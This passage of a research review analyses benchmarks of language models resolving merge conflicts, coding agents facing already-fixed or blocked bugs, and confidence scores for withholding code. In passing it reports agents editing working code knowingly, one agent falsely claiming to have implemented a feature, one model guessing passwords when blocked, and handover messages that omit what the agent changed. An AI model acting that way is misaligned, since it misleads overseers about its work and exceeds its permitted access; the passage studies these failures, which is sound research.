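Java is one of the easier languages for the models, along with PHP and Python. C is harder, and the models left many more conflicts in place in C, which suggests that abstention rises at least roughly with difficulty.

Among these models, Gemini scores best on Java if λ is below about 1.41, and Grok 4 scores best if λ is between 1.41 and 2.22. Above that, leaving every conflict alone scores best. Per 100 hunks, Gemini resolves 22.8 more correctly than Grok 4 and 16.2 more wrongly, and the ratio of these differences is 1.41. Across all languages, Grok 4 overtakes Gemini at a λ of about 1, and above 1.52 it scores worse than leaving every conflict alone. Grok 4 would rank well down a list ordered by correct merges, both for Java and across all languages.

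### Acceptable answers that count as wrong

All of these ratios treat "different code" as wrong, though Schesch and Ernst themselves call such answers only possibly incorrect.

The best evidence on how often a resolution that differs from the committed text is still acceptable comes from an older model. *Program Merge Conflict Resolution via Neural Transformers* (Svyatkovskiy, Mytkowicz and colleagues, 2021), by a team largely from Microsoft, presents MergeBERT, which narrows a conflict down to the few words that clash and then picks one of nine patterns, such as taking the left version or putting the left before the right. The team showed 25 professional developers from eight open-source projects 122 conflicts that they had resolved themselves within the past year. None of MergeBERT's top three suggestions for these conflicts matched the committed text, so an automatic score would have counted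 all 122 as failures. The developers accepted at least one suggestion for 66 of them, or 54%.

In 54 conflicts, the suggestion was equivalent to what the developer had written. For example, two branches had renamed the same variable slightly differently. The developer had kept one name and MergeBERT the other, and the developer had no preference. In 10 more, the developer had included an unrelated change in the merge, which MergeBERT reasonably left out. Of the 56 conflicts without an acceptable suggestion, 20 needed information from outside the conflicting code. In one, the developer had deleted a check for missing values because a new project-wide setting made it unnecessary, which no model could have inferred from the conflict alone.

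The 54% does not apply directly to Gemini. The developers could choose among three suggestions, while *Merge-Bench* grades one. They also judged the suggestions with a member of the research team on the call, which may have made them generous. MergeBERT's scoring ignored only spacing, while *Merge-Bench* also ignores comments, so *Merge-Bench* would have accepted some equivalent answers that MergeBERT's scoring marked wrong. On the other hand, Svyatkovskiy and colleagues left out conflicts they considered trivial, such as those over formatting, where an alternative answer is most likely to be acceptable.

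A sensitivity check shows how much depends on the unknown share. Suppose that the same proportion of each model's non-matching Java answers were acceptable after all:

| Acceptable share of "different code" | Gemini's break-even ratio | Grok 4's break-even ratio | λ at which Grok 4 overtakes Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| A quarter | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Half | 4.7 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

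These values cover a plausible range, though they are not estimates, and over that range Gemini goes from harmful at λ = 2 to useful at λ = 4. Much smaller errors would be enough to overturn the remark about negative benefit. On Java, Gemini breaks even at λ = 2 if about one in 18 of its non-matching answers is acceptable, which seems very likely. Across all languages, it would take one in four, which is quite possible.

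Labels can also be wrong in the other direction, when a model repeats a developer's mistake and is marked correct. MergeBERT's suggestions helped two of the 25 developers find bugs in merges they had already committed. If 5% of Gemini's matches repeated such mistakes, its break-even ratio would fall from 1.8 to 1.6. This drop is small compared with the changes in the table, so the published ratios are probably too low.

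### Similarity scores and compulsory answers

A more lenient label does not solve the problem. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *CONGRA*, collected 44,948 conflicts from 34 large projects in C, C++, Java and Python. They accept an answer if it is more than 80% similar to the developers' text on any one of three measures, which compare characters, fragments of code and approximate meaning. If the developers wrote `if balance >= minimum_amount:` and the model writes `<=` instead, the line does the opposite of what they wanted, but it differs in only one character out of 29 and is 97% similar by the character measure.

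On this scale, Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, got 83% of the Java conflicts right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, got 62.5% in *Merge-Bench*. The conflicts differ, but the scoring probably accounts for much of the gap.

A later hand check by some of the same researchers gives an idea of the errors. In *Rover*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled 300 of their own tool's resolutions, put each one back into its file, checked the syntax and then read the result.

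| Similarity to the developers' text | Resolutions checked | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 66% or more | 100 | 78 |
| 33% to 66% | 100 | 59 |
| Below 33% | 100 | 2 |

Resolutions with higher similarity scores tended to be better merges, but 22 of the 100 most similar were unacceptable, 15 of them because the file no longer had valid syntax. More than half of the resolutions with middling similarity were acceptable. A 66% cut-off would accept 22 bad merges and reject 61 good ones. The 22 matter most for net benefit, because each would count as a gain when it should count as a loss of λ.

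ConGra also differs from *Merge-Bench* in its prompt, which tells the model to provide the merged code and gives it no way to decline. When a model returned nothing usable, the researchers asked again up to ten times, but DeepSeek-V2 still failed to produce a usable answer for about 23% of the C conflicts. These failures lower its accuracy, but they don't show which conflicts the model would have left alone if it could. A team can therefore use ConGra to rank models by how many conflicts they resolve, and use its precision figures to roughly estimate the error rate of a tool that always acts, but can't use it to measure the value of abstaining.

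Some studies report only average similarity. Campos Junior and Murta (2026) do this in *LLM-based vs. Search-based Merge Conflict Resolution*, which compares a trained model, MergeGen, with a search over combinations of existing lines. An average of 0.8 could mean that every merge is slightly off or that four in five are perfect, and these outcomes have very different consequences. They also found that MergeGen sometimes returned an empty resolution for long inputs. Unlike an empty patch, an empty resolution deletes both developers' work, so evaluators should not count it as an abstention.

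### Two newer models

*Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (Shen, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, both newer than any model in *Merge-Bench*. The main comparison uses 49 Java conflicts in which people had judged the two sides to be truly incompatible. Each model had to produce a resolution. Software then checked the file for invalid syntax and duplicate declarations. If it found an error, it sent the error back to the model, which had up to four more attempts.

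A third model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether each answer did the same thing as the developers' merge. Before relying on it, Shen tested it on 292 resolutions that rule-based tools had produced and people had already labelled. It accepted none of the 111 bad resolutions and 117 of the 181 good ones (65%). Few merge studies measure the error in their labels.

| | Matches the developers | Does not match | Abstained | Break-even cost ratio | Net benefit, λ = 2 |
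|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29 | 18 | 0 | 1.6 | −7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27 | 22 | 0 | 1.2 | −17 |
| AutoMerge | 18 | 20 | 10 | 0.9 | −22 |
| JDime | 17 | 14 | 16 | 1.2 | −11 |
| IntelliMerge | 13 | 14 | 22 | 0.9 | −15 |
| FSTMerge | 6 | 15 | 18 | 0.4 | −24 |
| KDiff3 | 2 | 2 | 45 | 1.0 | −2 |

The last five rows are rule-based tools. Net benefit is a number of merges, not a percentage. Some rows add up to less than 49 because the judge could not grade every output.

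Shen compares accuracy, so an abstention counts as a miss, and the models score 55% and 59% against 37% for AutoMerge, the best of the tools. Shen acknowledges that the models lead because they answer more often, not because they answer better, but argues that a developer gains more from a proposal for every conflict than from slightly better proposals for some. This is reasonable if the developer reads each proposal and can easily discard a bad one. If the tool writes its answers straight into the code, the table favors KDiff3, which resolved four conflicts and does the least damage at λ = 2.

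However, if the strict judge also recognised only 65% of GPT-5.4's acceptable answers, the model's 27 matches would imply about 42 acceptable answers and 7 wrong ones, and its break-even ratio would rise from 1.2 to about 6. JDime's ratio would rise nearly as far. The correction could therefore make most of the tools look useful without showing much about which is best.

The judge's error rates also may not carry over to text that a language model wrote. Five of the models' resolutions, counting easier conflicts outside the table, failed the final check for syntax and duplicate declarations. The judge accepted four of them, although it had rejected every bad resolution from rule-based tools. Shen concludes that a parser should check the structure of the code whatever the judge decides.

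With 49 conflicts, the margin of error on each model's success rate is about 14 percentage points. The results don't show that newer models have solved the problem, or that they have made no progress since *Merge-Bench*. Shen also tried a prompt that lets the models declare a true conflict and abstain, but excluded its results from these figures. In one example both models abstained, and Shen counts this as a correct detection, although abstaining counts as a miss for a rule-based tool.

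### From one hunk to a whole merge

A developer usually needs every conflict in a file to be resolved correctly. ConGra's conflicts came from 23,334 files, an average of 1.9 per file, and one merge can involve several files. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 65% of its attempts on Java. If errors are independent, a model with that accuracy would resolve both conflicts correctly in 42% of two-conflict files and all three in 27% of three-conflict merges.

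When one wrong hunk spoils the merge, the break-even ratio falls from nearly 1.9 for a single hunk to about 0.4 (0.27/0.73) for three. Better labels would help here too. If half of Gemini's non-matching answers were acceptable, it would be right on 82% of its attempts and complete 56% of three-hunk merges correctly, which would raise the three-hunk break-even ratio to 1.3.

Assuming that errors are independent is pessimistic, because hunks in the same merge often come from the same pair of changes. If the errors always occurred together, the figure would stay at 65%. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, but *Merge-Bench* scores hunks one at a time, so its results don't show where.

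Abstentions also accumulate across hunks. Claude Opus 4 left 21% of the Java hunks unresolved, so under the same assumption it would leave at least one unresolved in about half of all three-hunk merges. Those merges would count as unhandled if results were scored by whole merge. The developer would still have less to do than before, and the remaining conflict markers would give them a reason to open the file, where they may notice an error in a neighbouring hunk.

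### One prompt and one level of caution

Each row of the *Merge-Bench* tables reports a model's results with one prompt, a narrow view of the code, and whatever tendency to abstain the model happened to have. Changing any of these could change the results considerably.

In *How Effectively Do Large Language Models Help with Build Conflict Resolution?*, Towqir, Zang and colleagues tested how the prompt affects a model's success on a related problem. Build conflicts are merges that Git completes but that then fail to compile. o4-mini fixed 24 of 83 when given the complete changes on both branches, and 51 when the prompt also singled out the few lines responsible. The researchers judged every answer by hand against the developers' fix. If all the other answers were wrong, the better prompt raised the break-even ratio from 0.4 to 1.6.

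A model's answers also depend on which parts of the project it is shown. In the *Rover* experiments, Zhang and colleagues replaced the 20 lines nearest to the conflict in the prompt with code that the conflict depends on, wherever it was in the project. The average character similarity of the same model's answers rose from 60% to 68%. MergeBERT's developers needed outside information for 20 of their 122 conflicts. In such cases, a model shown only the neighbouring lines must either guess or abstain.

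Schesch and Ernst consider it straightforward to make a model leave more conflicts in place by changing the prompt or the training. Whether that would raise net benefit depends on which conflicts the model leaves. To match Grok 4's Java results, Gemini would have to withhold 39 of the 97 answers it gives per 100 hunks, and 16 of those 39, or 42%, would have to be wrong. If it withheld answers at random, 35% of them would be wrong. A confidence score only slightly better than chance would therefore raise Gemini's break-even ratio to Grok 4's, and a good one could raise it well beyond that.

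## Agents tested on tasks that need no change

Unlike a merge conflict, a bug report can describe a problem that no longer exists. An agent that edits the code anyway is wrong, even if its patch is tidy. Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether coding agents recognise such cases, and whether the caution that helps there does harm on other tasks.

### Two hundred bugs that were already fixed

Gloaguen and colleagues built FixedBench from 200 randomly chosen tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the part of SWE-bench whose bug reports and tests people have checked. In each task, the project's own fix was already the latest commit, and the agent could run the program and its tests immediately. Remembering the fix from training data would not help a model, because the correct patch was empty.

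The tests covered five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B) in four harnesses, the programs through which a model reads files and runs commands. When prompted with only the bug report, the agents changed working code in 35% to 65% of the tasks.

Both agents correctly abstained a little more often when they had clearer evidence. When the repository also contained a test for the fixed bug, Sonnet 4.6 correctly abstained in 72.7% of the tasks instead of 65.0%, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 70.0% instead of 60.5%. Both still made unneeded changes in more than a quarter of the tasks. Without the version history and a working installation, their rates of correct abstention fell to 50.0% and 52.5%.

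Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran a smaller version of the test on four models and found unneeded edits in 60% to 90% of runs. GPT-5 abstained most often, in 40% of its runs, but had submitted a patch in all 250 of its runs on live bugs, so its decision to edit or abstain depended at least partly on the state of the code. The percentages are rough because Mehta ran each model only five times on each of ten tasks.

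### Naming abstention as a success

The wording of the prompt had a large effect on how often the FixedBench agents correctly left the code alone:

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 mini | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 60.5% | 65.0% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 36.5% | 56.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 47.5% | 65.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it, or report that it is gone and change nothing | 88.5% | 80.5% |

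The last two prompts both include an instruction to reproduce the bug first, but only the last one, the cautious prompt, lists leaving the code alone as an acceptable result. This raised GPT-5.4 mini's rate by 41 percentage points. The cautious prompt didn't reduce the number of fixes on the original tasks, where the bug was still present. GPT-5.4 mini fixed 60.8% of those with the plain bug report and 65.5% with the cautious prompt, while Sonnet 4.6 fixed 72.0% and 72.5%. Both differences are well within the margin of error.

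More reasoning made no clear difference to how often GPT-5.4 mini correctly abstained. Gloaguen and colleagues raised its reasoning effort through four settings, and its rate of correct abstention went from 61.5% to 65.8%, with a margin of error of about seven points. The table above gives 60.5% for what appears to be the same configuration as the highest setting. That 5.3-point difference is larger than the 4.3-point rise across the four settings.

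Sonnet 4.6's logs help explain why the cautious prompt works. GPT-5.4 labelled the agent's behaviour in each log, and about 80% of its labels matched human labels on a sample of 50. Sonnet 4.6 looked at the version history in 64% of the runs where it correctly abstained, but in only 31% of the runs where it made an unneeded edit. In 87% of the runs with an unneeded edit, it fixed something similar to the reported bug instead.

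Some agents noticed that the bug was gone and edited the code anyway. With the plain bug report, Sonnet 4.6 did this in about 18 of 200 runs. When the prompt told it to reproduce the bug and then fix it, it recognised the existing fix in 79.5% of runs but left the code alone in only 65.5%, so it must have edited knowingly in at least 28 runs. With the cautious prompt, the two figures were almost equal, at 81.0% and 80.5%. Trying to reproduce the bug showed the agent that it was already fixed, but the agent often edited anyway unless the prompt allowed it to stop.

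Newer models show a similar gap. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models repair tasks in which the reported bug was absent. In 66% to 96% of runs, depending on the model, the agent ran code that showed this before changing anything. To pass, an agent had to submit an empty patch and report that the bug was absent. Only 10.7% of runs passed, and none of GPT-5.6 Sol's 102 runs did. These percentages are not comparable with FixedBench's, which does not require a correct explanation.

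### Broken code that looks fixed

An agent that readily accepts existing code may also accept a bad fix. To test this, Gloaguen and colleagues took 150 tasks that a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, had failed to solve and left its failed patches in the code, so abstaining was a mistake.

| Agent and prompt | No edit | Wrong edit | Correct fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 77.3% | 17.4% | 5.3% |
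| GPT-5.4 mini, cautious prompt | 93.6% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 70.7% | 20.6% | 8.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, cautious prompt | 81.3% | 12.7% | 6.0% |

The cautious prompt cut GPT-5.4 mini's edits from 22.7% of the tasks to 6.4% and its fixes from 5.3% to 2.9%. The failed patch reduced fixes far more than the prompt did. Without the patch, GPT-5.4 mini fixed 24.4% of the same tasks and Sonnet 4.6 fixed 27.3%.

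Both agents abstained more often on this broken code than on code with a working fix. With the plain bug report, GPT-5.4 mini left 77.3% of the badly fixed programs alone, compared with 60.5% of the properly fixed ones. The badly fixed set contains harder bugs, which may account for some of the difference. Still, an agent that could tell a good fix from a bad one should abstain more often on the properly fixed programs. The cautious prompt raised abstention on both kinds of code, so it seems to have made the agents less willing to edit but no better at judging when an edit was needed.

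*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures that judgement directly, mostly on tasks outside programming, such as booking travel. Each of its 263 pairs contains a task the agent should carry out and a nearly identical one it should decline, and the agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. An agent that always acts or always declines scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. FixedBench doesn't pair tasks this way, so a high abstention rate there can come from good judgement or from a general reluctance to edit.

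A larger test of inherited mistakes suggests that newer agents still have the problem. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 198 pieces of work that one agent had submitted as complete although hidden tests still failed. They gave each to a second agent with the original request and no hint that anything was wrong. On the 90 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, GPT-6 Sol succeeded 65.6% of the time when it started from scratch and 33.5% when it inherited the faulty work. GLM-5.3-Flash's success rate fell from 68.9% to 15.4%. In 59% to 88% of the failed attempts, depending on the agent, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start.

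In one case, Gemini 3.8 Flash read the inherited code, ran the package's own tests, which passed, and submitted without changing a file. It claimed in its final message that it had implemented the requested feature. Eleven hidden tests still failed, although the same agent had passed all eleven when it started from scratch.

### The value of a mistaken abstention

If abstaining scores zero, the net benefit of each prompt on the 150 broken programs can be calculated from the table. For GPT-5.4 mini, it is 5.3 − 17.4λ with the plain bug report and 2.9 − 3.5λ with the cautious prompt. The cautious prompt results in 2.4 fewer fixes and 13.9 fewer wrong edits per 100 tasks, so its net benefit is higher when λ exceeds 2.4/13.9, or about 0.17. For Sonnet 4.6, the threshold is 2.7/7.9, or about 0.34. By this measure, the cautious prompt is better even when a wrong edit does much less harm than a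 correct one does good.

Under the same formula, even the cautious prompt scores below zero when λ is above 0.83 for GPT-5.4 mini or 0.47 for Sonnet 4.6, and the best policy is to leave all 150 bugs in place. The cautious prompt permits the agent to change nothing only if the bug is gone, so an agent that follows this policy will report live bugs as fixed. The policy would be reasonable if each abstention kept the bug report open for somebody else.

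Suppose such a false report does m times as much harm as a correct fix does good, with both now measured relative to the bug staying open and everyone knowing it. GPT-5.4 mini makes 16.3 more of these reports per 100 tasks with the cautious prompt than with the plain bug report. The plain bug report is then the better prompt whenever λ is below (2.4 + 16.3m)/13.9.

| Harm of a false "already fixed" (m) | Plain prompt is better for GPT-5.4 mini if λ is below | Plain prompt is better for Sonnet 4.6 if λ is below |
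|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 2.52 | 3.03 |

If a wrong patch and a false report are equally harmful, the plain prompt is always better, because it produces more fixes and all other outcomes are equally bad. A wrong patch is probably somewhat worse, since it adds faulty code and usually comes with a false claim of success too. The calculation assumes that every abstention includes a false report. FixedBench scores only the patch, not the message to the user, so the actual share of abstentions with a false report is unknown and could differ between the prompts.

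### Documentation that may not need an update

In *DoGBench*, the agent receives a code change or a report of missing documentation, and must either update the user documentation or leave it alone. Of the 117 items used for the main results, 82 need an update and 35 do not. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each made the right decision on 95 items (81.2%), but they made very different mistakes.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
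|---|---|---|
| Unneeded patches | 18 | 5 |
| Missed updates | 4 | 17 |
| Needed patches without a critical defect | 32 | 20 |
| Needed patches with a critical defect | 46 | 45 |

Even when agents were right to edit, most of their patches had a critical defect, such as a false statement about how the product behaves. If those patches count as wrong, GPT-5.6 Sol made 12 more correct edits than Opus 4.8 and 14 more wrong ones, so it scores higher only if λ, the penalty for a wrong edit relative to the credit for a correct one, is below 0.86. This count is harsh, because a maintainer could repair many of the defective patches.

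The benchmark's mix of items also favours agents that edit readily. More than two thirds of its 117 items need a documentation update, but its developers found that about six routine pull requests need no update for every one that does. At that ratio, GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates would produce about 309 unneeded patches and 5 missed updates in 700 pull requests, while Opus 4.8's would produce 86 unneeded patches and 21 missed updates. The share of correct decisions would fall to 55% for GPT-5.6 Sol and rise to 85% for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol would be the better choice only if λ were below about 0.07.

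This projection is rough. With 35 no-change items, the margin of error on GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unneeded patches is about 17 percentage points. The developers also left out some changes that should be easy to recognise, such as new version numbers, so the true rate on routine work may be lower. Some no-change labels rest only on the project not having updated its documentation within 90 days. If the maintainers forgot to update it, a useful patch would count as unneeded. Two of the benchmark's developers work for Promptless, a company that builds documentation agents.

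In the logs, agents that edit unnecessarily have often found an internal name that sounds like something users would see, or an existing page that mentions the changed component. They take this as proof that an update is due and look for somewhere to put the text, without reconsidering whether the update is needed. Agents that miss an update have often searched the documentation for a feature, found nothing and concluded that the project left it out on purpose, when the task may have been to add the missing page.

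### When the agent cannot finish

Abstention can also be right when the bug is real but something outside the agent's control prevents a fix. The main experiment by Chen and colleagues used barriers such as read-only source files or a missing package. In 98.6% of runs, agents had seen enough to recognise the barrier, on average within eight steps. A third of the runs still continued to the limit of 80 steps, often without a final report. Haiku 4.5 named the barrier and cited evidence for it in 4.2% of its runs, compared with 89.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Gemini 3.5 Flash tried to guess passwords in 16.4% of its runs.

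The researchers then added a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions to use it for lasting faults in the environment. The share of runs that reached the step limit fell from 33.5% to 6.6%. When agents handed over a task, 99.7% of their messages fully described the barrier, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already changed or checked. The person taking over needs that information too, especially if the agent has left an edit half-finished.

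When the reported bug was absent, the tool made almost no difference, with appropriate endings at 10.7% without it and 11.5% with it. The instructions had presented the tool as a way to report broken environments, and agents apparently did not infer that they could also use it for mistaken bug reports. In ten other runs, agents handed over the task because of a fault that would have cleared after two failed attempts, and submitted empty patches for bugs they could still have tried to fix.

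### What an unneeded edit costs, and how often it arises

FixedBench counts every unneeded code change equally, whether it breaks the program or does nothing. GPT-5.4 labelled 47% of Sonnet 4.6's runs with unneeded edits as including a change that had no effect on the program, although human labellers used that label less often. Such a change mostly wastes a reviewer's time, so its λ may be well below that of a wrong merge.

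Other unneeded edits break working code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on projects whose instructions no longer matched the code. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the outdated instructions, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed. Adding one sentence to the instructions stopped the rewriting completely. Claude Code never rewrote existing code, with or without the sentence.

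Agents also risk damage by continuing after they have fixed a live bug. *Termination Lag* (2026) found that, in the successful runs it examined, a third to more than half of the steps came after the first correct patch. Of the runs that reached a correct patch, 61% to 96% kept it correct to the end, depending on the setup. In most of the others, the agent broke the patch and then repaired it.

These results matter more to teams with a larger share of stale bug reports. Gloaguen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which up to 49% of bug reports were duplicates, but this is not an estimate of stale reports, because two people can report the same bug while it is still open. For GPT-5.4 mini, the cautious prompt prevents 28 unneeded edits per 100 stale reports, which works out to 1.4 per 100 reports received if 5% are stale and 14 if half are.

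The team would also need to know how many of its reports concern bugs that somebody has fixed badly, because the cautious prompt does harm on those. Suppose a wrong patch and a false "already fixed" each do as much harm as a correct fix does good. With GPT-5.4 mini, the cautious prompt then does as much harm as losing 4.8 correct fixes per 100 badly fixed bugs. If an unneeded edit is just as harmful as a wrong patch, the prompt is worth using unless badly fixed bugs outnumber stale reports by almost six to one. If an unneeded edit does only a tenth as much harm, the prompt is worth using only when there are at least 1.7 stale reports for every badly fixed bug.

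## Tests of confidence scores for withholding code

A cautious prompt made agents edit less often but did not make them better at judging when an edit was needed. Researchers have tested several confidence scores that might improve this judgement, mostly on short programs that a model writes from scratch. Filtering with the best scores removes nearly all of the wrong programs but also many of the correct ones.

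### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model writes code one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The confidence score that takes the least compute is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities, so a program full of unlikely tokens scores low. But the probabilities depend on how the code is worded as well as what it does. If a model is equally likely to write `x += 1` or `x = x + 1`, the score makes it look unsure, even though both lines do the same thing.

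Token-level uncertainty predicts correctness much better for some models than for others. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, measured its correlation with the share of hidden tests that programs passed on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. A good uncertainty score would have a correlation close to −1. Across seven open models, the correlation ranged from −0.43 to +0.27, and the two largest models had the strongest negative values. The highest value was for Qwen3-14B, whose less certain programs tended to pass slightly more tests.

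Rathnasuriya and Yang tried 16 uncertainty measures on code generation, defect prediction and vulnerability detection, and none worked reliably for all three. In their preliminary results on MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks, the model answered only the 80% of tasks with the highest confidence scores, and just over 70% of those programs were correct. At λ = 2, the net benefit is roughly 8 points per 100 tasks.

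A tool can also ask the model how confident it is. Jeong, Kim and Park (2026) tried this with GPT-4o in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, but could not keep the share of accepted programs that were wrong below their 20% limit. GPT-4o is old, so the result may not hold for current models.

### Agreement between several programs

Another approach, which doesn't require knowing the correct outputs, is to have the model write several programs for the same task and run them all on the same inputs. Programs that give identical outputs on every input form a group. If nearly all the programs fall into one group, the model is consistent, and the tool accepts a program from that group.

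Semantic entropy measures how widely the programs spread over the groups. A group containing a share p of the programs contributes −p ln p, and the entropy is the sum over all groups. For twelve programs, the entropy is 0 if they are all in one group, 0.69 if they are split evenly between two groups, and 2.48 if each is in its own group. On LiveCodeBench, the correlation between semantic entropy and correctness was between −0.60 and −0.74 for all seven models. Wei and colleagues also grouped programs by similar text or meaning without running them, but this generally worked less well.

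Entropy treats any two groups as equally different, even if their programs disagree on only one input in ten. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, therefore measure the distance between programs by how often their outputs differ. To compute their main score, they multiply every other group's share of the programs by that group's distance from the program the user would see, and add up the results.

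In one example, eight of ten programs agreed and the other two crashed on negative numbers, a tenth of the inputs. The score was 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the chosen program was correct. In another task the programs also split eight to two, but the chosen program was in the smaller group and the groups differed on every input. The score was 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, and all ten programs were wrong. Entropy is the same in both cases. But counting how many programs agree with the chosen one would also have distinguished the two cases, so the examples are weak evidence for measuring distance.

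The wider results suggest the same. For GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench, a wrong program had a higher uncertainty score than a correct one 84% of the time, where chance is 50%. A version of semantic entropy in which a language model judges whether programs are equivalent scored 61%. But an appendix gives 82% for what appears to be ordinary entropy over groups of programs found by running the code. Most of the improvement over 61% therefore seems to come from running the programs, and little from measuring distance.

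### Errors that all samples share

Programs sampled from a model can agree with one another and still all be wrong. Wei and colleagues give an example in which a program must remove numbers from the end of a list until it has collected every number from 1 to k, and return the number of removals. For the list 3, 1, 5, 4, 2 and k = 2, it has to remove 2, 4, 5 and 1, so the answer is 4. Qwen3-8B wrote three programs that counted only the removed numbers from 1 to k, which would give 2. All three behaved identically, so the entropy was zero. More samples would not help if the model misreads the task in the same way each time.

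A model's programs often share the same wrong behaviour. On easy LiveCodeBench problems where at least three of six programs were wrong, at least five of the six did so in 49% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 31% for GLM4-9B. With three programs from each model instead, the figure fell to 6%, partly because any five matching programs must then include some from both models. In that 6% of cases, both models made the same mistake, so using a second model gives no warning.

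In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently and the system compares their outputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which the versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Programmers with similar training tend to misread a specification in the same way. Language models trained on much the same public code may do so too, but comparing their outputs can still help when their errors are only partly related.

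A second model helped in most of the tests by Wei and colleagues, especially when it came from a different developer. Pairing Qwen3-8B with GLM4-9B strengthened the correlation from −0.67 to −0.74, while pairing Qwen3-14B with the smaller Qwen3-8B strengthened it only from −0.69 to −0.70.

### Error and coverage after withholding

For a developer, the correlation matters less than how many programs remain after withholding and how many of those are wrong. Wei and colleagues set a threshold that let through 5% of the wrong programs and reported what share of the correct ones also passed. The table converts their figures to shares of all problems, using the proportion of correct programs implied by their accuracy figures. Wei and colleagues label those accuracy figures as belonging to a 10% threshold, but they fit the 5% threshold for every model.

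| Model | Signal | Coverage | Wrong among accepted | Net benefit per 100, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None, accept all | 100% | 44% | −33 |
| | One model | 24% | 9% | +18 |
| | Two models | 43% | 5% | +36 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | None, accept all | 100% | 30% | +11 |
| | One model | 14% | 11% | +10 |
| | Two models | 36% | 4% | +31 |
| gpt-oss-20B | None, accept all | 100% | 11% | +66 |
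| | One model | 36% | 2% | +35 |
| | Two models | 54% | 1% | +52 |

Withholding raises Qwen3-8B's score from negative to positive but lowers gpt-oss-20B's, because 89% of gpt-oss-20B's programs are correct and the strict threshold discards many of those. With a threshold that lets through 10% of the wrong programs, two models would score +75, better than accepting everything. A fixed limit on the share of wrong programs accepted therefore suits some models but not others. The thresholds also appear to have been set on the same problems used to test them, which would make the results look somewhat better than they would on new problems.

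He and colleagues chose their threshold on separate data. With GPT-4o-mini, which solved 49% of the problems, the tool accepted 6.4% of the wrong programs, slightly above the intended 5%, and correctly decided whether to accept or withhold a program 74.5% of the time. These figures imply coverage of about 30%, with 11% of the accepted programs wrong. Net benefit at λ = 2 rises from −52 to about +20 per 100 problems, and the tool breaks even at a λ of about 8. These are averages, and accuracy varied by nearly ten percentage points between subsets of the data.

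Subject to that limit, the researchers picked the threshold that gave the most correct decisions. Accepting a wrong program and withholding a correct one count as equally bad under this rule, so it is the same as maximising net benefit at λ = 1.

In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the model writes 64 programs and 64 tests for a task. Some tests are invalid, such as one for the Fibonacci number at position −1, and correct programs may handle them differently, so the tool discards tests on which most programs crash or the outputs vary widely. It then refuses the task altogether if no group contains a large enough share of the programs.

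On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, the tool had to refuse 30% of tasks to keep Qwen2.5-Coder-32B within a risk limit of 0.2. Meeting the same limit with a score based on token probabilities required refusing more than 80%. The limit is much more lenient than it sounds, because a task counts as failed only if three attempts all fail, and a refused task counts as zero risk. With 70% of tasks accepted, an average risk of 0.2 allows three failures in a row on up to 29% of the accepted tasks. A model that is right only 42% of the time on each attempt has a 20% chance of failing three times in a row, whereas at λ = 2 a single edit needs a 67% chance of being right. The results don't include the single-attempt error rate on accepted tasks, so they can't be converted to net benefit.

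### Selective generation with a guaranteed error limit

A team can also choose the error rate it will tolerate and derive a threshold from it. Jeong and colleagues do this with a statistical guarantee. They collect problems with known solutions, run each solution on inputs from a fuzzer (a program that generates varied inputs), and use the resulting pairs of inputs and outputs as tests. The model writes its own program for each problem, and they use the tests to estimate how often that program gives the right output. In the main experiments, a program counts as correct if it would pass at least 65% of such tests.

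The method then uses these calibration problems to choose a threshold. For each candidate, it counts the wrong programs among those it would accept. A small sample can contain few errors by luck, so the method uses a cautious upper estimate of the true error rate and adds five percentage points to allow for mistakes in the test-based labels. It looks for the lowest threshold that keeps this total within the limit, because that accepts the most programs. The error rate among accepted programs on new problems is then within the limit with 90% confidence.

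The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but with a poor one there may be no threshold that meets the error limit, as happened with CodeLlama 13B. In that case, the method returns the lowest error limit it can support.

With GPT-4o on APPS, a large set of programming problems, 43.6% of all programs were wrong. With a limit of 30% and token probabilities as the score, the tool accepted 33.7% of the programs, and 22.7% of those were wrong. Per 100 problems, that is 26.05 correct programs and 7.65 wrong ones, so the net benefit at λ = 2 is

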